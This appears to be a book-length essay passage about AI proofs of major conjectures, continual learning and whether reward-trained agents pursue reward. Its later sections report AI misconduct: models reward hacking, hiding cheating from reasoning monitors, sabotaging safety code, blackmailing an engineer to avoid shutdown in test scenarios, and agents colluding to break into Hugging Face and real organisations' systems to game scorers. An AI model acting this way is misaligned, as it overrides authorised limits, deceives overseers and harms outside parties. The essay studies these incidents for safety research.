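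In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quoted the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof depends on a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing an answer with so much redundancy that a few spot checks show whether it is mostly right. The new code differs from the two that researchers had been using, called the long code and the short code.

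Her reaction is the best evidence that a model has invented a concept, because few people know the earlier attempts as well as she does. But she sent it on the first night, before anyone had understood the proof, and she still suspects that a more natural code would also work.

People were also close to a proof. Dor Minzer of MIT and two students, Fei Yumiao and Wang Shuo, had already proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 conjecture, after Minzer had worked on related problems for seven years. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that their proof also uses a new error-correcting code. They heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September and posted a 95-page paper three days later. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) also covers this race. OpenAI's model probably didn't get its idea from their paper, since the rumours came before the paper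 was posted. It seems that the problem needed a new code and that both humans and a language model could invent one.

### Three weeks in November

In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the output varies noticeably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved that some input always has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶, where d is the polynomial's degree.

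This matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm outputs "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. An ordinary computer can read the most influential input, then the next, and stop when no remaining input makes much difference. For yes-or-no questions about random data, it can predict the quantum computer's output in most cases without reading vastly more inputs than the quantum computer does.

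Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much of the proof came from the startup's software and how much from Claude. Human experts have already understood the proof and written an exposition. It goes beyond anything people had written, but Aaronson thinks mathematicians would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years.

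The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as random ones would be. The number of primes up to n should differ from a standard estimate by not much more than √n. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is too high by about 130, well below √n, which is 1,000.

*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Claude and Alpöge's proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed every step.

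*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's own account of who did what. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two arguments that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the right version of the real problem. From there, by his account, Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof builds on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who solved a related problem using a function with repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude looked for one by repeatedly applying the theta lift, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish mathematicians.

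Two more results followed within days. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Researchers have treated this problem since the 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. It compares two sums of products of a matrix's entries, one with plus and minus signs and one with only plus signs. Short formulas exist for the first, and the companies proved, with different bounds, that none exist for the second.

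The next day OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices can be done in about n^(9/4) steps and that no method can do substantially better. Aaronson (2026) says in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving any lower limit above n² to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### New concepts or new combinations

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, predicted in a March interview that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge's description sounds like a new connection.

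In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, disputes how much this proves. He points out that nobody has yet reported a new technique or concept from the proof, and argues that current AI couldn't have found it without Alpöge. Quanta Magazine also says the proof needed Alpöge's guidance, but that other recent AI results didn't seem to need a human guide. Marcus's criticism is therefore stronger against the Riemann proof than against the Unique Games proof.

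Byrnes could reply that the models recombined existing concepts and that imitation can go no further. That fits the unit distance result well but fits Moshkovitz's description of a new code badly. His other option is to attribute the results to reward training with automatic checks, but then he would have to give up the view that language models get nearly everything from imitation.

The Riemann proof also counts against his claim about notes. Alpöge's timeline starts with an argument in OpenAI's October release and ends on 16 November, so in six weeks he and Claude built several layers of new mathematics on an idea that was also new. The proof's 17.4 million lines wouldn't fit into any published model's context window, so Claude must have relied heavily on results it had written down earlier.

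Two facts count against treating this as a pass on Byrnes's linear algebra test. First, Alpöge was learning throughout and could carry his understanding of the project from one session to the next. Second, Lean lets a model use an earlier result without grasping why it is true, because the checker guarantees that it is correct. A student who had to trust every theorem in a textbook could still derive new ones, but it would be odd to say she understood the subject.

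### Tests on AI research

Problems in AI research are less precisely posed than those in mathematics, and researchers have begun to test models on them directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend they matched the experts' best attempts only three or four months earlier.

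Epoch AI, a research group, got a much weaker result the same month in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior knowledge of the human method.

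Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that humans had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the human answers rejected both results.

These findings are compatible, because choosing the next experiment well is different from coming up with a method. The negative results fit Byrnes's theory, but they cover one method and two questions. OpenAI's October model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Given three randomly chosen problems, a system with that success rate would fail all three about 83% of the time, so three failures are weak evidence of where the limit is. Finding the limit would require running Epoch's test on dozens of unpublished methods, and each method would stop being useful for the test once a new model had been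 trained on a description of it.

### Models that have read only old text

One way around that problem is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and test whether it can discover what came later. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who hosts a popular podcast about AI, suggests one measure of general progress would be how quickly an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

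A training cutoff of 1700 is much too early to test whether language models can go beyond their data. No human could have deduced general relativity from the books of 1700 alone. Physicists needed another 215 years, new mathematics, and measurements such as the slight anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers reported in 1859. Far less text also survives from before 1700 than developers use to train a modern model, so a model might fail only because it was badly trained.

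A later cutoff date would work better. Text written before about 1850 contains little or nothing about matrices, so researchers could train a model only on that text and then give it a modern textbook. That would be close to the experiment Byrnes proposed. Some researchers expect that Talkie, an existing model trained on old text, would learn modern science much better if it were trained on modern texts than if it were given them in a very long context window. No one seems to have published an experiment that settles this.

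### Learning after release

Companies also worry about frozen weights, for a more practical reason than Byrnes does, because an AI employee is less useful if it forgets everything overnight.

Training a released model on each day's work would be the obvious solution. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting: the new training overwrites what the model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from early 2026, contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the cortex absorbs them slowly. It describes several ways to get something similar:

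- **LoRA** leaves the main weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, which works for modest updates. Doc-to-LoRA speeds this up with a second network that reads a document and produces the extra weights directly.
- **Titans**, from Google, adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when something surprises it.
- **Nested Learning**, also from Google, has layers that update at different speeds. The model that Google built this way had at most 1.3 billion parameters.

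Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning probably just makes a model forget a little less. People still have to prepare the model's data, whereas humans decide for themselves what to learn from.

Cursor has already retrained its Composer model as often as every five hours, using reinforcement learning on real coding sessions. This shows that frequent updates are practical when a company has many users doing similar work and clear signs of whether the code was good.

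For most other purposes, developers rely on notes. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model that has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If the model does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it has room for 50 days of notes. By then a new model may be out that can inherit and compress them. Developers could also train a model to write useful notes by rewarding it according to how well a fresh copy performs with them.

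The essay grants that notes give the model information but don't make it smarter. Abilities improve only with the next model. If releases came close enough together, the combined process would amount to continual learning, but Byrnes's question about how to choose what goes into each training run would remain.

No method has performed best overall on 2026 benchmarks that test models on a series of changing tasks. Storing lessons in the prompt helps quickly but then hurts performance on later tasks. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger version of itself preserves knowledge but is bad at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning handles changing facts best, as long as the reward signal is clean.

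Insiders' forecasts have varied widely. Transformer reports that in 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026 Patel still held that models lack basic learning abilities. He said GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editing. But he expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will take over AI research and fix the remaining weaknesses.

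### What a proof checker provides

Suppose 1% of an AI's attempts at a problem are right. In 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and a perfect checker will find it. If the checker also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, it will pass an average of about 25 wrong answers along with 5 right ones. An accepted answer then has about a one-in-six chance of being correct, compared with 1% for an answer chosen at random without a checker.

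Lean is an almost perfect proof checker, and it makes a difference even within mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers the next day because of sign errors, and repaired 14 others. Aaronson noted on 20 November that mathematicians and companies had retracted several AI results without Lean certificates, but none with them. Medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean's library, which Marcus says contains over two million lines of mathematics written over years by at least hundreds of people.

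A company founder gets feedback that is slow, noisy and expensive. If a product fails, the cause might be the product, the price or the economy, and the founder can't try hundreds of other versions to find out. Agents can run market simulations, but many strategies that succeed in a simulation would fail in a real market. The mathematical results provide little evidence about whether agents could build an innovative company over several years, which is Byrnes's main example of what superintelligence requires.

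New sciences also differ from these problems because someone has to come up with the questions. The model had to answer the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot had already written down. Proposing the conjecture was a major contribution, since it gave researchers something to work on for 24 years, and no checker could have marked it right or wrong in 2002. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a different theorem about the same subject along the way. This is a modest example of an AI finding its own result, still far from founding a field.

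AI research falls somewhere in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which in his view includes making better AI. Patel agrees, because a model's skill at predicting unseen text is easy to measure, and changes that improve it, such as the transformer, have often helped with other tasks. Patel also discusses an objection from Cindy Wu, who argues that someone first has to define a measure that a model can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI.

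Wu's objection is strongest for abilities that nobody can measure well, such as running a company, and weaker for continual learning, since researchers can test whether a model remembers what it learned last week. If language models turn out to need a new learning algorithm, finding one may be the kind of problem they are getting good at.

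## Whether systems trained by reward pursue reward

Developers trained the agents behind those proofs partly by reward. In the same year, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' computers during tests. The remedy may depend on whether they were pursuing reward. If they were, they are close to the machine Bostrom warned about, even though they began as text predictors.

### What the update strengthens

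The REINFORCE formula given earlier covers a single action. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions before it gets a score, so developers apply the same idea to the whole attempt:

Δθ = η (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

As before, θ is the network's parameters and η is a small step size. R is the attempt's score, b is a baseline such as the group average in GRPO, and the sum runs over every action. After a better-than-usual attempt, the update makes all its actions more likely, including the pointless ones. But pointless actions appear just as often in worse-than-usual attempts, so their effects mostly cancel. Over time, training strengthens whatever processing in the network tends to come before a high score.

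The formula takes no account of why that processing led to a high score. Suppose a model has two ways of repairing a program. An honest repair passes the tests 60% of the time, while code written only to satisfy the tests always passes. In the simplest case, where one adjustable number controls the choice and the model takes the shortcut with probability p, the average push towards taking it more often is proportional to

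p(1 − p)(1 − 0.6)

At p = 10%, the average push is 0.036. At p = 0.1%, it is about 0.0004, or about a ninetieth as strong, and at p = 0 it is zero. If honest repairs also passed every time, the average push would be zero for any p, and the model would tend to keep the habits it started with. So the effect of reward depends heavily on what a model already does when reward training starts.

### Turner's argument and the case of planners

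In 2022 Turner concluded from this mechanism that "reward is not the optimization target". For example, a trainer might press a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Just before each press, the robot's processing has been about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens that processing. No plan to get the button pressed has ever led to a press, so training has not strengthened any such plan. If the robot became cleverer, it might work out what the button does. But by then its goals would concern rubbish, and if it pressed the button itself, it would become a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. It would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone, much as people who know what heroin does have a reason not to try it.

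One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people organise their lives around doing so.

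Turner limited the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. Critics replied that the most worrying systems would plan, and that planners do aim at reward. With unlimited time, AlphaZero's search would reach the end of every possible game, where only the result counts, and it would correct any tendency to overvalue capturing pieces. Go programs of this kind give away points when they are ahead, because a narrow win earns the same reward as a large one. Turner responded that AlphaZero's network plays very well without search, and that much of the system's skill therefore consists of learned judgements that only correlate with winning.

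*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* provides terms for this disagreement. A direct optimiser chooses by evaluating possible outcomes when it has to act, while an amortised optimiser has already learned which response goes with which situation. A satnav optimises routes directly, whereas a commuter who has driven the same way for ten years relies on amortised optimisation. If a bridge closes overnight, the satnav finds another route, but the commuter still drives to the bridge. REINFORCE by itself tends to produce amortised optimisers. AIXI is the extreme case of a direct optimiser, and Turner agrees that it would seize control of its reward.

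Even a planner doesn't have to aim at reward. It looks for actions that its value function rates highly, and that function has only learned from past rewards. If every binned piece of rubbish led to a button press, that history fits both a value function that rates tidy rooms highly, which would make the planner tidy, and one that rates button presses highly, which would make it try to get the button pressed. The critics are right that search makes an agent pursue something, but what it pursues depends on how the value function generalised.

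Reasoning models fall between systems that act from learned habit and systems that plan by scoring options against an explicit objective. They usually have no separate value function, but they write out several plans and pick one, which is a kind of search at run time. The standard they use to choose is partly visible in the text. A model that considers what would repair a program is working on the task, and reward has influenced it only through past training, whereas one that considers what the grader will accept is aiming at the score.

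Turner has since conceded that the 2022 argument wrongly assumed language models wouldn't know about reward early in RL training, when an agent's goals are forming. Language models are trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating AIs before RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about the score that they already have. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it on its own. The proposed test is whether a model reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task when the alternative is doing the task for no reward, and whether it tries to influence the reward signal itself.

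### The boat and the coin

Two experiments with small game-playing agents show different ways training can go wrong. The first is an example of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored about 20% more on average than human players.

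Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game. The only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin in later tests, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal. Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

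The boat's designers wrote a bad scoring rule, and the agent learned to score well under it. CoinRun's scoring rule was fine, but its agent gave up points to pursue something that had always accompanied them in training. Turner's argument predicts the CoinRun result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL automatically creates a desire for reward. But a language model, unlike the CoinRun agent, has a concept of reward, so it could generalise in ways that neither of these agents could.

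### Models that learned to cheat

Anthropic tested this on a language model in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers continued training a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Claude's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected.

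At about the same point in training, the model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In about half its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims. When it worked on the code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

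When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Both versions of the model were rewarded for the same cheats, so they should have turned out much the same if they had simply learned to pursue reward. Each seems instead to have learned something about what kind of model it was, because one had broken the rules and the other had followed instructions.

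*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern without any RL. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code led it to give malicious answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

Many researchers explain such results by saying that post-training selects a character. To predict text, a pretrained model has to continue the words of doctors, liars, helpful colleagues and fictional robots. Post-training then makes one of these characters, the assistant, the usual speaker. An example of the assistant cheating is evidence about the assistant's character, and the model may give it other traits that cheats have in the pretraining text.

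The November experiment can't show how often this happens in normal training, because Anthropic taught the model about cheating and chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded. It shows that reward for one narrow behaviour can have wide effects. Cheating spreads much less readily to tampering with the reward. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of cheating, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear. The model then had a chance to edit the code that calculated its reward, and did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as a successful prediction, but a model without the special training never edited the code, so the training had some effect.

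### Training on what a model writes about itself

Researchers often judge a model's motives from the reasoning it writes before acting, so it matters whether training can distort that reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts was also applied, by mistake, to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had seen a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they deliberately penalised a model's reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without saying so.

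This can follow from the update formula. The penalty lowers R when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, so the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. If the shortcut still helps the model pass, using it without mentioning it earns more reward. The penalty could produce this silence without the model having formed any plan to deceive. A developer who looked only at the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gave its accident as an example of why it avoids penalising models for what they write in their reasoning.

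In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional emergencies, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. They concluded that the cause was a gap in Claude's safety training rather than accidental reward for such behaviour. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so it left Claude without guidance when it acted as an agent. Claude then treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it predicted an AI in such a story would do. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

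They compared several remedies on older models, using three kinds of fictional emergency:

| Training | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None of the extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last remedy is the most interesting because its examples look so little like the test. In them, a person has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. It needed only 3 million tokens, whereas Kutasov and colleagues needed about 85 million of test-like examples to get the same result. The rate rose to 19% when they left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories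 of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

These gains lasted through a later round of RL, but that round used tasks designed to reward harmless behaviour, so it didn't test whether good conduct survives months of reward for passing software tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

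Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got a related result by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which models were trained on documents about how they should behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Developers therefore can't work out a model's goals just from the behaviour it was rewarded for or shown in training.

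### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work alone had begun exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

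Mistakes in the test made many of these agents' tasks impossible to complete. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score anyway. Roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, though the investigators found the two motives hard to separate. Some had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

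This is the closest case so far to the agent that the old theories described, because the agents were pursuing a score they knew they hadn't earned. They also knew the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that it was "outside intended scope", but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Agents sometimes raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. None tried to alert a human, and some that considered it decided it wasn't their task.

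But much of what they did makes little sense for an agent pursuing a high score for itself. They shared discoveries when they had nothing to gain. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One described such an act as "altruistic". Sometimes an agent gave up little, as when it judged its own chances to be close to zero, but others with a large remaining budget also spent it on helping.

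It is also unclear whether "the score" here means reward. The agents were taking an evaluation, and developers normally record evaluation scores without using them to change the network. For an agent instructed to pass, getting the scorer to accept its answer is almost the same as doing the task, so an agent trying only to finish its assignment by any means still available would have paid the same attention to the scorer.

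The social setting seems to have mattered a great deal. Of the at least tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, only 1,200 exchanged messages. But over 90% of the 533 that were active in the group during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Reward training might have made each of them willing to cheat, but it doesn't obviously explain why they called each other peers and accepted orders from strangers, unless OpenAI had also rewarded agents for working in teams.

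### Anthropic's own incidents

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. They worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In some cases, they tried to stop. Anthropic faulted the models for recklessness, because they kept trying to solve the exercise even when this could cause harm, and for biased reasoning, because they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

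Claude Mythos 5 was the worst case. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. In July Anthropic had accepted this as an honest mistake. It then reran the model from points partway through the incident, with edits that made the surroundings look more real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to recognise that the surroundings were real. The model's belief therefore appears to have come at least partly from its motivation to continue.

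Anthropic now says that its claims in July about what Claude believed were too strong, given that it based them on what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the Hugging Face investigation, since its account of the agents' motives also comes largely from their written reasoning. Rerunning the agents with edits would provide better evidence. For instance, investigators could tell an agent that no one will score its work and see whether it still joins.

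Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated it as within the scope of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is encouraging, because an agent that would do anything to finish would go ahead regardless of authorisation. A third model stopped as soon as it identified the systems as real, but in most reruns from the same point it carried on.

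In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause. Biased reasoning occurred during RL but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards weren't directly encouraging it. Adding more alignment training to the RL reduced it.

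Mythos 5 was also inconsistent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a different test, which the British government's AI Security Institute ran with internet access deliberately switched on. The model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A fixed drive for reward, or for finishing the task by any means, would not by itself explain why the other 34 runs were different, though they may have offered fewer opportunities.

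### Three explanations and how to test them

Researchers could explain this behaviour by saying that the systems seek reward, that they pursue their tasks recklessly, or that they play a character learned from human text. Each makes different predictions about tests that developers could run:

| Explanation | The model can get a high score without doing the task | The model is convinced that nobody will score its work | Developers change only what it has read about AI |
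|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks reward | It takes the score | It loses interest or stops cheating | Little changes |
| It pursues tasks recklessly | It still tries to do the task | It carries on as before | Little changes |
| It plays a character | It does what the character would do | It does what the character would do | Its behaviour changes a lot |

Recklessness describes Anthropic's incidents best. Reward training can easily produce it, because the reward usually depends on whether the agent finished the task, not on whether it harmed anyone outside the exercise. If caution prevents even a few successes, the update weakens it. The Hugging Face attack also fits if the agents understood their task as passing, though recklessness alone doesn't explain their generosity.

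The character explanation has the strongest experimental support, since behaviour changed when researchers changed stories, names and permissions. It also explains how agents could speak of altruism and a collective in the middle of an attack, as people in a crowd might. But it can explain almost anything after the event, because human text contains every kind of character. It is useful only when someone predicts which texts will produce which behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

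Reward-seeking in the strict sense has the least support. No published experiment shows a model passing Turner's test after ordinary training, and models have rarely altered their own reward when they had the chance. But this is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it seems, because a capable reward-seeker would usually do the task to get its reward. It would be distinguishable only when something other than doing the task earned more reward. The Hugging Face agents' attention to the scorer is what early reward-seeking would look like.

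The explanations can also both be true. Reward may determine how often a model cheats, while the text it was trained on may shape how it interprets the cheating. If so, the balance could shift toward the ruthlessness that Byrnes predicts as developers use more RL. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5, which doesn't fit a steady trend in that direction, but their alignment training had also improved, and outsiders don't know how much RL each model received.

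Separating these influences would require experiments on the training itself. METR has asked for independent researchers to be allowed to search developers' training data for similar incidents, and The Decoder reports that METR would also like particular parts of the data removed to test their effect. Removing the exploitable tasks would show how much of the recklessness comes from reward, while removing stories and discussions about misbehaving AIs before pretraining would show how much comes from the character. The first experiment requires only a new round of RL, but the second requires pretraining a large model from scratch, which few organisations outside the leading companies can afford.

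## Other designs under development and the economic pressure towards agents

The agents in those incidents were language models that developers had also trained with reinforcement learning. Some prominent researchers expect AGI to need a different design, and since late 2025 several of them have left large companies to build one. Their projects show which alternatives will get a serious test, though they can't settle which design AGI will have.

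### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) divide recent AI into periods. In the era of simulation, AlphaGo and its successors mastered tasks with exact rules and clear scores. In the era of human data, language models became general by learning from text. Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to learn mostly from data they generate by acting in the world. They argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because new theorems and inventions aren't in the data yet.

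They propose four changes:

- **Streams.** An agent keeps learning for months or years, whereas a chatbot usually starts each conversation afresh.
- **Actions.** It operates computers, instruments and robots as well as exchanging text with people.
- **Rewards.** Its score comes from measured consequences, such as exam results or the strength of a new material. An expert's opinion of a proposed action isn't enough, because the agent could never discover a strategy that the expert underrates.
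- **Planning.** It learns a world model, and may learn to reason in some form more efficient than human language.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that wrote formal proofs. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Few goals have a proof checker, so Silver and Sutton suggest letting users shape the reward. A fitness assistant might have the reward

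r = w₁ × (hours of sleep) + w₂ × (steps walked) − w₃ × (resting heart rate)

The agent learns to maximise r, while a slower process adjusts the weights to make users more satisfied. If someone's knees hurt because the agent keeps telling them to walk, their complaints reduce the weight w₂. Silver and Sutton think people could correct a bad reward in this way before it did much damage, though they admit there is no guarantee.

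Byrnes objected in 2025 that this leaves the alignment problem unsolved, because an agent that plans well enough could get good feedback by deceiving or pressuring the user. The objection is fair for very capable agents, since people can correct an agent only while they can see what it is doing wrong. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give humans fewer chances to intervene.

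A more immediate problem is that many actions produce no usable score. *Echo* (2026) points out that when an agent changes something in a digital workspace, nothing automatically shows whether the change did what the user wanted. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) avoids this problem by having agents try actions and learn from what happens next, without a reward. Silver and Sutton could therefore be right that agents should learn from experience but wrong that this requires a reward.

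Part of Silver and Sutton's forecast has already come true in language models. RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, and they cited DeepSeek-R1 as an early sign of the change. But the companies that use RLVR still train their models on human text first.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, does not use human text. Fortune (2026) reported that he left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to start the company in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the approach as reinforcement learning with "no pre-training" and no human data. *Current Portfolio*, by EQT, another investor, describes a "superlearner" meant to discover everything from its own experience, starting with basic movement.

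Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round to date. Four of the six people it later named as cofounders came from DeepMind, and three of those four had worked with David Silver on AlphaStar. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power and had no product at that point.

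The best precedent is AlphaZero, which became stronger than AlphaGo without seeing human games. But Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. Even when two players move at random, one of them wins, so AlphaZero received useful feedback from its first game. Because it played against itself, its opponent was also always about as good as it was.

Most intellectual work offers nothing similar. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10⁵⁰ of producing a given ten-token answer. It would need a long series of easier tasks to learn from first, and something would have to invent them. "Reward is Enough", which Silver and Sutton also co-wrote, had argued that a rich environment would supply the tasks, but it did not show how long the learning would take.

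Silver and Sutton themselves write that earlier RL agents never moved from simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data offered a way to do so. Ineffable is giving up human data, but its engineers may find a replacement, perhaps by rewarding curiosity or having agents set tasks for each other. If they do, it would be the clearest evidence so far that general intelligence can come from reward alone.

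### The Bitter Lesson and Oak Lab

*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen, the company of the game developer John Carmack, in July. His new company is Oak Lab, which he founded with Khurram Javed, a former student. Its backers include Radical Ventures, Sequoia and Amplify, according to *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Nichols, 2026).

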